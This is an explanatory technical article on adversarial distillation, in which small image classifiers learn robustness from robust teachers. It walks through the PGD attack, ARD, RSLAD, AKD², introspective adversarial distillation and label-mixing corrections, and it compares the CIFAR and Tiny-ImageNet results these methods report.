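# Unreliable robust teachers and adaptive trust in adversarial distillation

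## How a small network learns robustness from a larger one

Adversarial distillation trains a small image classifier to withstand deliberately altered images. The small network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another network (the teacher), usually a larger one, that already withstands them. Each network takes an image's pixel values and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Most research on the method uses the thumbnail photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as aeroplane and cat, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

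Adversarial distillation combines two older techniques. One is adversarial training, which makes networks robust but works less well on small ones. The other is knowledge distillation, which compresses a large network into a small one but often loses the robustness. The combination is of practical interest for phones, vehicles and other devices with too little memory or power for a large network.

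### Adversarial inputs and how an attack finds them

An adversarial input is an ordinary image altered to make a classifier choose the wrong class, with changes too small for a person to notice. A network without special training has almost no resistance to such inputs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on clean CIFAR-10 images in the ordinary way. It classified 94.65% of clean test images correctly, but 0% after a standard attack.

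The search radius, ε, limits how much the attack can change each colour value in an image. These values run from 0 to 255, and the usual radius on CIFAR is 8/255, so each value can move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The permitted versions of an image x form a small box around it, and the attack searches that box for a point where the network fails.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It tries to increase the network's cross-entropy (CE), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. It proceeds in five steps:

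1. Start at a random point x̃ inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to every pixel value. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value makes the prediction worse.
3. Move every value by a fixed step β in the harmful direction, whatever the size of the gradient.
4. Pull any value that has left the box back to the edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

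For a network f, one round of this is

x̃ ← Π[ x̃ + β · sign(∇CE(f(x̃), y)) ]

where Π stands for the projection. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, used ten rounds with β = 2/255 during training, and the later work described below kept those settings. Four rounds in one direction carry a value from the centre of the box to its edge, so ten leave the attack room to change course.

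### Training against the attack

Adversarial training runs this attack inside the training loop and teaches the network the correct class of whatever the attack finds. Written as an optimisation problem, it is a minimum over a maximum:

min over weights θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over x̃ in the box around x of CE(f(x̃), y) ]

PGD searches for an approximate inner maximum, and the outer minimization is an ordinary weight update on the point that the search returns. Every update changes the network, so the search has to start again for each new batch of images, which makes training slow. On one graphics card, Goldblum and colleagues measured 41 hours to adversarially train MobileNetV2, a network built for phones, and 5 hours to distill it from a ready-made teacher on clean images alone.

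TRADES, a widely used variant from 2019, minimises the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a weighted penalty on the difference between the network's probabilities for the clean image and for its altered copy. Its inner search maximises that difference instead of the cross-entropy.

Ordinary networks can train far past the point of fitting their training images without much harm on new ones, but adversarially trained networks lose robustness on new images late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this robust overfitting and tied its onset to the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which scales the weight updates. In their CIFAR-10 run, error on attacked test images rose from 43.2% shortly after that cut to 51.4% at the end. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*,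 describe the same pattern in the loss, with cross-entropy falling throughout on attacked training images but eventually rising on attacked test images. *PRBench* (2025) still counts adversarial training among the most promising defences and still lists overfitting as a significant defect.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point where robustness on held-out images peaked. This sacrifices some accuracy on clean images, which improves with longer training, according to *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021). The same paper lists common regularisers that do not help, including weight penalties and the image-mixing technique Mixup.

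### How researchers score robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, so it depends on the attack. PGD-20 is PGD with twenty rounds. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, replaces the cross-entropy with the gap between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for a wrong class. Papers in this field usually run it with PGD's update rule.

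AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy as its loss and the other a rescaled gap between scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that flips the predicted class. The fourth, Square, uses the network's outputs without gradients. An image counts towards AutoAttack accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

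Every attack of this kind gives an upper limit on a network's true robustness, because failing to find an adversarial input does not prove that none exists. PGD can overestimate robustness because it follows the gradient, and some networks have flat or misleading gradients while remaining easy to fool, a condition known as gradient masking. Defensive distillation, a 2016 method that trained a network on the softened outputs of another of the same design, seemed to resist attack until Carlini and Wagner broke it. Goldblum and colleagues attributed its apparent robustness to gradient masking.

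PGD can overstate robustness even in standard adversarial training. Zi and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 51.11% accuracy under a 20-round PGD attack but 45.83% under AutoAttack. That gap is larger than any difference in AutoAttack accuracy between the distillation methods they tested on the same network and dataset. A gain of a point or two under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness.

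Because of robust overfitting, results also depend on whether one compares the best checkpoint (the saved weights with the highest robust accuracy during the run) or the last. Zi and colleagues report both for their adversarially trained ResNet-18, which fell from 45.83% AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint to 43.64% at the last, while its clean accuracy rose from 83.38% to 84.44%. A method that prevents the late decline benefits when last checkpoints are compared, while comparing best checkpoints shows whether it raised the peak. The best-checkpoint figure is somewhat too high if the same images are used to choose the checkpoint and to score it.

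### Why small networks gain less, and what a teacher adds

An ordinary classifier has to classify each training image correctly, while a robust one has to do so for every point in the box around the image, which takes a more intricate boundary and more parameters. In Zi and colleagues' results with TRADES, larger networks were more robust. A WideResNet-34-10 reached 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 49.23% and a MobileNetV2 47.17%. Goldblum and colleagues count about 46.2, 11.2 and 2.3 million parameters in the three networks, respectively.

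Network size may not be the whole explanation. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), networks that limit how fast their output can change with the input fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with certified robustness, after 3,000 passes over the data, but did much worse on test images. The amount of training data limited these networks, although the experiment doesn't show whether they could robustly fit a much larger dataset.

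A teacher gives the student more information about each image than the usual training target, the hard label, which names one class and gives every other class zero. A soft label is the teacher's full set of probabilities, so it can also show that the cat in an image looks somewhat like a dog and hardly at all like a ship. Knowledge distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues put in its present form in 2015, trains the student to reproduce these probabilities.

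To do that, training needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities S lie from the teacher's T. Distillation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(S, T) = Σ Tₖ · log(Tₖ / Sₖ), summed over the classes k

Papers on adversarial distillation write the student first in the divergence, as here, though many textbooks use the reverse order. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and the teacher assigns them probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) while the student assigns (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.7·log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.1), which is 0.39 − 0.18 + 0, or about 0.21. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

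Training adjusts the student to reduce this number. A network's last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the teacher stays fixed, only the term −Σ Tₖ log Sₖ depends on the student, and its derivative with respect to the student's logit for class k is Sₖ − Tₖ. In the example the gradient is (−0.3, +0.3, 0). Training moves against the gradient, so the update raises the cat logit, lowers the dog logit and leaves the ship logit unchanged. The hard label "cat" would give (−0.6, +0.5, +0.1), a larger gradient that would also lower the ship logit, even though the student's ship probability already matches the teacher's.

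The temperature, t, controls how much detail the probabilities show about the less likely classes. Dividing the logits by t before the softmax flattens the probabilities. At t = 2, the teacher's (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), and at t = 30, the value Goldblum and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it becomes roughly (0.35, 0.33, 0.32). Flattening also shrinks the gradient, both because the logits are divided by t and because the probabilities move closer together, so distillation losses usually include a factor of t² to restore the scale.

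The source of a soft label matters more for robustness than how soft it is. Zi and colleagues used their own distillation method to train the same ResNet-18 student on three kinds of soft label. At the best checkpoint, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.88% with labels that spread a fixed share of probability over the wrong classes, 42.87% with the probabilities of a teacher that had no adversarial training, and 51.49% with those of a robust teacher.

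### Three ways to use a robust teacher

Plain distillation on clean images can transfer robustness, but unreliably. Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into a MobileNetV2 without training the student on adversarial inputs. Under PGD-20, the student had 38.21% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 44.46%. A more robust teacher, a TRADES-trained WideResNet with 56.61% accuracy, produced a student with only 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, a robust WideResNet transferred almost no robustness.

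Their answer was Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), which attacks the student during training and asks it to give, on the attacked image, the answer that the teacher gives on the clean one. The loss for the outer step is

ARD: α · t² · KL(Sᵗ(x̃), Tᵗ(x)) + (1 − α) · CE(Sᵗ(x), y)

where the superscript marks probabilities at temperature t, and α sets the balance between imitating the teacher and classifying clean images correctly. Goldblum and colleagues mostly set α to 1, which removes the second term. The inner search is the one from adversarial training and maximises the student's cross-entropy against the hard label. With the TRADES-trained WideResNet as teacher, the MobileNetV2 student now reached 50.42% under PGD-20, against 46.90% for the same network after adversarial training alone. ARD students sometimes surpassed their teachers. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 distilled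 into a fresh ResNet-18 went from 44.46% to 51.21%.

ARD's advantage looks smaller under AutoAttack, which appeared the year after ARD. In Zi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, an ARD-trained MobileNetV2 scored 48.34%, two points above adversarial training and about one above TRADES. On ResNet-18, ARD had no advantage over TRADES, scoring 49.19% against 49.23%. Two 20-round PGD attacks, which differed in details such as step size, ranked these ResNet-18 networks in opposite orders, with ARD 0.52 points ahead under one and 0.61 behind under the other.

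Zi and colleagues' own method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), drops the hard label altogether and fixes the temperature at 1:

RSLAD: (1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S(x̃), T(x))

The inner search also changes. It maximises KL(S(x̃), T(x)) to find the point in the box where the student's probabilities are furthest from the teacher's probabilities on the clean image. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 student reached 51.49% at its best checkpoint, 2.30 points above ARD. Part of that margin came from longer training, because RSLAD ran for 300 passes over the data and ARD for its original 200. When Zi and colleagues also trained ARD for 300 passes, it reached 49.70% and the margin fell to 1.79 points. RSLAD outperformed plain adversarial training by 5.66 points at the best checkpoint and 7.68 at the last, and the larger gain partly reflects the late decline that RSLAD avoided.

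The two groups got different results from the new inner search. Goldblum and colleagues generated their attacks with KL and found that it lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Zi and colleagues put RSLAD's search into ARD and gained 0.65 points of AutoAttack accuracy, but they used a different student and a stricter attack for scoring, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

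In RSLAD's tests with six teachers of increasing size, the ResNet-18 student's AutoAttack accuracy rose up to the WideResNet-34-10 and then fell, even though the teachers kept getting more robust. Zi and colleagues called this robust saturation and attributed it to the gap in complexity between teacher and student, but their test could not isolate size because the largest teachers were trained with another group's recipe. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, also find that stronger teachers do not necessarily yield more robust students, and argue that the capacity gap does not fully explain this.

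The third method came out of the work on robust overfitting and had little to do with compression. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, used two teachers, one adversarially trained and one trained in the ordinary way, to smooth the student's outputs, and averaged the student's weights over the later part of training. Across five datasets, Chen and colleagues reported gains of 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy and 3.72 to 6.68 in standard accuracy. Later papers call the distillation part AKD². Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, restate its loss, with the recommended weights, as

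AKD²: 0.25 · CE(S(x̃), y) + 0.5 · t² · KL(Sᵗ(x̃), Tᵣᵗ(x̃)) + 0.25 · t² · KL(Sᵗ(x̃), Tₛᵗ(x̃))

where Tᵣ is the robust teacher and Tₛ the ordinary one. Both teachers receive the student-crafted adversarial input x̃, and neither sees the clean image. These three losses, from 2019 to 2021, are the ones that later methods modify or use as baselines.

| Method | Inner search maximises | Targets in the outer step | Teacher's input |
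|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CE(S(x̃), y) | hard label | no teacher |
| TRADES | KL(S(x̃), S(x)) | hard label on x; the network's own S(x) on x̃ | x (the network is its own teacher) |
| ARD | CE(S(x̃), y) | T(x) on x̃; hard label on x if α < 1 | x |
| RSLAD | KL(S(x̃), T(x)) | T(x) on both x and x̃ | x |
| AKD² | CE(S(x̃), y) | hard label and both teachers' T(x̃), all on x̃ | x̃ |

### The clean image or the attacked one

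The most consequential difference is in the last column. ARD and RSLAD use the clean-input target, T(x), which trains the student to give the same answer everywhere in the box. AKD² uses the adversarial-input target, T(x̃), which trains the student to copy the teacher's answer at the attacked point, including any change from its answer at x.

The two targets can push the student in opposite directions. In the earlier example, suppose the student gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the attacked cat. If the teacher gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image, the clean-input target raises the student's cat logit. But if the attack also misleads the teacher, so that it gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on the attacked image, the gradient from the adversarial-input target is (+0.1, −0.1, 0), and the update lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit. Such cases matter because Zhu and colleagues found that the teacher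 misclassifies a growing share of student-crafted inputs as training goes on. The clean-input target keeps those errors out of the loss.

The clean-input target also takes less computation. Goldblum and colleagues point out that one can compute the teacher's outputs on the training images once and store them, whereas T(x̃) requires a pass through the large network for every new adversarial input. They also tried T(x̃) in place of T(x) in ARD and report that both clean and robust accuracy fell, though they give no figures.

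Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack are less decisive. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher and a student of the same architecture, ARD scored 48.05% and AKD² 48.08%. With a TRADES-trained teacher, ARD led by 1.40 points and AKD² scored below the teacher. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, the two methods were within 0.13 points of each other with either teacher. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the better target may depend on whether T(x) or T(x̃) is more informative for a given teacher. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the teacher's input, because AKD² also uses the hard label and a second teacher with no adversarial training.

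## Trusting the teacher only in part

Zhu and colleagues reported that teachers misclassify more and more student-crafted inputs, and in the same paper they proposed introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) as a remedy. IAD aims to rely less on the teacher for images where the attack misleads it, and more on the student's own probabilities for the clean image. The paper first appeared in 2021 and then at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. The method's two variants, IAD-I and IAD-II, extend ARD and AKD² respectively.

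### The teacher's falling accuracy

In ordinary distillation, the teacher's answers stay the same throughout training because neither the teacher nor its input images change. Adversarial distillation also keeps the teacher fixed, but each pass over the data uses new student-crafted inputs. Zhu and colleagues tracked a robust teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-10 over 200 passes and found that it stayed level on clean images but fell on student-crafted inputs as training went on.

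They plotted this decline without tabulating it, but the scale of a related plot gives some idea of its size. That plot shows, over 100 passes, the number of training images for which the teacher classifies both the clean image and the student-crafted input correctly. Its scale runs from 38,000 to 46,000 images, or 76% to 92% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If the curve stays within the scale, the decline affects at most about 8,000 images, or 16% of the training set, and the teacher still classifies at least three-quarters of the student-crafted inputs correctly at the end.

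Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. The teacher was trained on adversarial inputs made against itself, not the student, and inputs made against the student become harder as the student becomes more robust. The second reason is more plausible. An attack on a barely trained student follows gradients that contain little information about the image, so the resulting perturbation has little effect on other networks. Once the student has learned features similar to the teacher's, a perturbation that fools one network is more likely to fool the other.

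Unfamiliarity with the student's inputs explains only part of the teacher's errors, because the teacher also does badly on attacks aimed at itself. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 used as a teacher on CIFAR-10 classified only 50.21% of test images correctly under PGD-20. Even a teacher that had trained on the student's inputs would probably misclassify many of them.

### Three cases and a missing fourth

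IAD first sorts the training images by whether the teacher correctly classifies each of the clean image x and the student-crafted input x̃. Zhu and colleagues speak of how far the student should "trust" the teacher, which in practice means how much weight each target gets in the loss.

| Teacher on the clean image | Teacher on the adversarial input | Recommended target |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | the teacher's soft label |
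| right | wrong | partly the teacher's soft label, partly the student's own |
| wrong | wrong | the student's own soft label alone |

There are good arguments for using the student's own soft label S(x), its current probabilities for the clean image. As training proceeds, the student becomes more accurate on attacked images while the teacher becomes less accurate on them. Zhu and colleagues plotted both trends and found that guidance combining the two networks was right more often than the teacher's guidance alone. Pulling S(x̃) towards S(x) also makes the student's output more stable across the box, as the penalty in TRADES does. And when the teacher misclassifies even the clean image, its output works like a wrong label, so using S(x) instead avoids training the student on a bad target.

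But S(x) can be wrong too. Images that a robust teacher misclassifies without any attack are usually hard, and a student with the same architecture will probably misclassify many of them. When it does, training the student to repeat its answer on the attacked image only makes a wrong answer more stable.

The number of clean images that the teacher misclassifies stays constant. Zhu and colleagues write that the teacher classifies fewer images correctly in both their clean and student-crafted versions, and more images correctly only in their clean version. In a caption in their preprint, the first group increases instead, but the caption in the ICLR version agrees with the text. The text must be correct, because growth in the first group would mean that the teacher's accuracy on student-crafted inputs was rising.

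The table leaves out one combination, in which the teacher is wrong on the clean image and right on the adversarial input. Zhu and colleagues argue that this case cannot occur, because the inner search maximizes the loss and so can only make a wrong prediction worse.

This argument would require the attack to maximise the teacher's loss, but it maximises the student's. For example, the teacher might narrowly misclassify a clean image of a cat, with probabilities of 0.44 for cat, 0.46 for dog and 0.10 for ship. If the student is most easily pushed towards "ship", the attack changes the image in that direction, and the teacher might then give 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.15 for ship. The teacher is now correct, although the same change made the student's answer worse.

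Even an attack on the teacher itself could turn a wrong prediction into a correct one. A higher cross-entropy means a lower probability for the correct class, but with three or more classes, the correct class can still become the most probable if the leading wrong class loses more. For instance, the teacher's probability for cat, the correct class, could fall from 0.40 to 0.36 while its probability for dog fell from 0.45 to 0.33.

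The missing case, in which the teacher is wrong on x but right on x̃, is probably uncommon. The teacher's accuracy falls during distillation, so perturbations that hurt the student must usually hurt the teacher too. However, Zhu and colleagues counted only the other three groups, and their plots don't show how often the fourth occurs. The case matters particularly for IAD-I, which weights the teacher by its answer on x̃ but uses its answer on x as the target. The teacher would get a high weight for its correct answer on x̃ while the student copied its wrong answer on x.

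### How the weight responds to the teacher's errors

IAD does not sort images into cases during training. It computes a continuous weight for each image from the teacher's probability for the correct class on the student-crafted input, which Zhu and colleagues write as P_T(x̃|y):

α = P_T(x̃|y)^β and γ = 1 − α

Here α is the teacher's weight, γ is the weight of the student's own soft label, and the constant β controls how fast α falls as the teacher's probability falls. In ARD and RSLAD, α is a fixed balance, but here it differs from image to image and changes on every pass. Computing α requires the correct label, even in a variant whose loss has no hard-label term.

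At 0.1, the value Zhu and colleagues used, β compresses very different probabilities into a narrow range of weights, even though they describe it as a way to sharpen the teacher's prediction.

| Teacher's probability for the correct class on x̃ | α at β = 0.1 | γ at β = 0.1 | α at β = 1 | γ at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
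| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A teacher that gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 is badly wrong in a ten-class problem, yet it keeps 79% of its weight. The weight α falls to one half only when that probability drops to about 0.001. The recommendation that the student rely on itself alone when the teacher is wrong on both inputs therefore never takes effect at this setting.

At β = 1 the weight equals the teacher's probability and comes much closer to the three recommendations, but the student was not clearly better. In a sweep with IAD-I on CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 1.91 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.08.

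The student's soft labels are of little use early on, when the student is still inaccurate. IAD therefore begins with a warm-up in which α is 1 and γ is 0 for every image, so that the student trains with plain ARD or AKD². When ResNet-18 was trained for 200 passes, the warm-up on CIFAR-10 lasted 60 passes for IAD-I and 40 for IAD-II, and on CIFAR-100 it lasted 80 for both. With WideResNet-34-10, it lasted only 5 passes on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100.

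### The two losses

The general form of IAD-I is

IAD-I: λ · CE(S(x), y) + (1 − λ) · t² · [ KL(Sᵗ(x̃), Tᵗ(x)) + γ · KL(Sᵗ(x̃), Sᵗ(x)) ]

where λ is the weight of the hard label. On CIFAR, Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0 and the temperature to 1, which leaves

KL(S(x̃), T(x)) + γ · KL(S(x̃), S(x))

The first term is the same as in ARD and keeps its full weight. Zhu and colleagues do not multiply it by α because a version that did was slightly less robust in their tests. IAD-I adds the student's own term, which lowers the teacher's share of the total weight, but only to 83% for an image on which the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.1.

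Like ARD, IAD-I uses the clean-input target, so the teacher's errors on student-crafted inputs affect only the weight of the student's own term. The argument for IAD-I therefore has to be looser. A failure on x̃ suggests that the teacher's knowledge near that image is poor, so the student needs another source of stability there.

When λ is 0, the loss contains no hard label, so if both T(x) and S(x) are wrong, neither term pulls the student towards the correct class.

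IAD-II does reduce the teacher's weight. With the published settings and a temperature of 1, it is

IAD-II: 0.25 · CE(S(x̃), y) + 0.5 · [ α · KL(S(x̃), Tᵣ(x̃)) + γ · KL(S(x̃), S(x)) ] + 0.25 · KL(S(x̃), Tₛ(x̃))

where Tᵣ is again the robust teacher and Tₛ the ordinary one. The loss takes AKD² and divides the robust teacher's share between that teacher and the student's own soft label. (The printed algorithm has a bracket that would also halve the weight of the ordinary teacher's term, which looks like a slip, since without it IAD-II reduces to AKD² when α is 1.) Here the teacher's errors on x̃ do enter the loss, so partial trust addresses them directly.

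The earlier cat example shows how much difference the added terms make. The teacher gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and ship on the clean image and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on the attacked one. The student gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the attacked image, and we assume it gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on the clean one. With the teacher's 0.3 for cat on the attacked image and β = 0.1, the weights are α = 0.89 and γ = 0.11. For simplicity, we treat S(x) as a fixed target.

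In IAD-I, ARD's term gives a gradient of −0.30 on the cat logit, and the student's own term changes it to −0.32. The update raises the cat logit by nearly the same amount in either case.

In IAD-II at β = 0.1, weighting the robust teacher's gradient of +0.10 by 0.89 and adding the student's own term reduces it to +0.07, which still points the wrong way. At β = 1, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and the gradient becomes −0.11, which points towards "cat". The final gradient points towards "cat" at both values of β. After the factors of 0.5 and 0.25, the teacher and student terms together contribute only +0.03 at β = 0.1, while the hard-label term contributes −0.15.

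The student's own term in IAD is the TRADES penalty with a weight that varies between images. TRADES uses a fixed weight, 6 in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, while the weight in IAD at β = 0.1 rarely exceeds 0.4. TRADES gains robustness from this penalty without any teacher, so an improvement from adding it may not come from protecting the student against a bad teacher.

### The reported gains

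In every comparison, Zhu and colleagues train a new student with the same architecture as its teacher. The teacher is the adversarially trained or TRADES-trained network with the highest accuracy on test images under a ten-step PGD attack. The experiments test whether IAD improves on its teacher and on earlier distillation losses, but not whether it helps compress a large network into a small one, which was the original purpose of ARD.

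The results below are AutoAttack accuracies in percent. Tiny-ImageNet is a harder dataset with 200 classes, and its results come from PreActResNet-18 networks, which are closely related to ResNet-18.

| Network and dataset | Teacher's training | Teacher | ARD | IAD-I | AKD² | IAD-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 46.70 | 48.05 | 48.66 | 48.08 | 48.58 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 49.47 | 49.92 | 50.17 | 48.52 | 48.91 |
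| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 21.55 | 23.34 | 23.66 | 23.47 | 24.06 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 23.46 | 25.36 | 25.84 | 24.36 | 24.45 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 50.37 | 51.57 | 52.11 | 51.70 | 52.29 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 52.00 | 52.08 | 52.68 | 52.12 | 51.85 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 27.46 | 27.96 | 28.39 | 27.80 | 27.89 |
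| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 26.53 | 27.92 | 28.63 | 27.84 | 28.01 |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | adversarial | 18.04 | 17.60 | 19.16 | 18.18 | 18.64 |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 15.86 | 17.26 | 17.66 | 17.13 | 17.82 |

The best evidence for IAD is that IAD-I is more robust than both its teacher and ARD in all ten rows. Its lead over ARD ranges from 0.25 to 1.56 points, with a median of about half a point. The lead does not depend on a weak attack either. In five of the six rows for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it is larger under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, which is the reverse of what gradient masking would produce.

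The leads are small, however. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained teacher, IAD-I gains 1.96 points over the teacher, and ARD gains 1.35. With the TRADES-trained teacher, IAD-I leads ARD by 0.25 points, or 25 of the 10,000 test images. The tables give one figure for each method, with no spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of these leads comes from chance in training.

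Tuning may also account for some of the advantage. Zhu and colleagues tried five warm-up lengths for IAD-I on CIFAR-10 with the adversarially trained teacher, and the student's AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 48.37% to 48.66%. The main result uses the length with the highest accuracy. With the lowest-scoring length, IAD-I's lead over ARD would have been 0.32 percentage points instead of 0.61.

IAD-II does less well. It beats AKD² in nine rows, though by less than 0.2 points in three of them, and loses by 0.27 points on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10 and the TRADES-trained teacher. In that row its student is also less robust than the teacher. The student is again less robust than a TRADES-trained teacher on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, at 48.91% against 49.47%, and ARD beats IAD-II there by 1.01 points.

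Zhu and colleagues report that "IAD-I or IAD-II" consistently improves on the earlier methods on CIFAR. One of the two has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in every row of the table, but it is IAD-I in seven rows and IAD-II in three, so someone choosing a variant before seeing the test results could not count on getting the better one.

### What the gains cost

IAD-I's extra robustness usually comes with lower clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 0.54 to 2.02 points below ARD's in nine of the ten settings, and in seven of those nine the loss is larger than the gain under AutoAttack. With the adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 82.09% for IAD-I, 83.13% for ARD and 83.06% for the teacher. The exception is WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained teacher, where IAD-I is 0.82 points better than ARD on clean images and 0.54 points better under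 AutoAttack.

IAD-II keeps more clean accuracy because of its ordinary teacher. In the same ResNet-18 comparison, it reaches 83.21%, 0.31 points below AKD². Its clean accuracy is higher than IAD-I's in all ten settings, so choosing between them partly means choosing between clean and robust accuracy.

The settings for Tiny-ImageNet make those two rows harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.9 for ARD and IAD-I, which in the printed loss gives nine-tenths of the weight to the hard label on the clean image. In the next sentence, they give λ as 0.1 for both IAD variants. If IAD-I used 0.1, its largest lead over ARD, 1.56 points, may come partly from a different balance between the hard label and the teacher.

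An earlier version of the paper also shows how much the comparison depends on the baseline. That version had a single form of IAD, and it reported very low AutoAttack accuracy for ARD on the harder datasets. With adversarially trained teachers, ARD reached 4.17% on Tiny-ImageNet and 16.36% on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-10. IAD scored 14.57 and 12.75 points higher, and Zhu and colleagues blamed ARD's failure on its full trust in the teacher.

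In the published version, ARD scores 17.60% and 27.96% in the same two settings, and IAD-I leads by 1.56 and 0.43 points. According to the stated settings, the published ARD on CIFAR-100 still learns from the teacher alone, so full trust in the teacher is unlikely to have caused the earlier failure.

The extra computation is moderate. Zhu and colleagues measured the average time per epoch and GPU memory use with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

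| Method | Seconds per pass | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 156.12 | 3,253 |
| IAD-I | 182.01 | 3,977 |
| AKD² | 147.10 | 2,397 |
| IAD-II | 167.23 | 3,249 |

IAD-I takes 17% more time and 22% more memory than ARD, so 200 passes take about 10.1 hours instead of 8.7. It needs the student's probabilities on the clean image for the added term, and the teacher's probabilities on the adversarial input to compute α. It also loses the saving ARD gets from storing the teacher's outputs in advance, because α changes with every new adversarial input.

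AKD² already runs the robust teacher on each adversarial input, so IAD-II only adds the student's pass on the clean image. IAD-II takes 14% more time and 36% more memory than AKD². These figures are for a teacher as small as the student. With a much larger teacher, the extra teacher pass in IAD-I would take up a larger share of the training time.

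## Correcting or replacing the teacher's wrong answers

IAD gives the student a second source of guidance where the teacher fails, but it doesn't correct the teacher's answer. Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *PeerAiD*, object that IAD and AKD² only reduce the effect of bad guidance without improving it. Researchers have tried four ways of improving the guidance: adding the correct label to the teacher's answer, rearranging the probabilities in the answer, training a different network to supply the guidance, and giving the teacher a nearby input that it classifies better. Each of these comes with other changes to the training, so a method's total gain over its predecessors shows little about how much the correction helps. Ablations, which add or remove one component at a time, provide better evidence.

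### Mixing the true label into the target

Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, train the student on a blend of the teacher's answer and the hard label. Their method, Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD), is separate from AKD² despite the name. Its loss is

AKD: CE(S(x̃), β · T(x̃) + (1 − β) · y)

where β, between 0 and 1, is the teacher's share of the target and has no connection with the exponent β in IAD.

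For the attacked cat, the teacher gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for cat, dog and ship. The blend gives cat 0.3β + (1 − β), or 1 − 0.7β, and dog 0.6β. Cat comes first when 1 − 0.7β > 0.6β, so β must be below 1/1.3, or about 0.77. In general, if the wrong class leads the right one by a gap g, the blend puts the right class first when β < 1/(1 + g). The gap can't exceed 1, so any β below 0.5 corrects every mistake. At β = 0.8, the blend corrects only mistakes with a gap below 0.25.

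The update can still help when the wrong class has the highest probability in the blended target. At β = 0.8 the target for the cat image is (0.44, 0.48, 0.08), which favours "dog". The student assigns "cat" only 0.40 on the attacked image, so training still raises the cat logit.

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so AKD amounts to a weighted sum of plain adversarial training and imitation of T(x̃). AKD² contains the same correction, with a weight of 0.25 on the hard label. The correction applies equally to every image, including those the teacher gets right. At β = 0.8, a correct teacher output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.76, 0.16, 0.08), which carries less information about which classes resemble each other.

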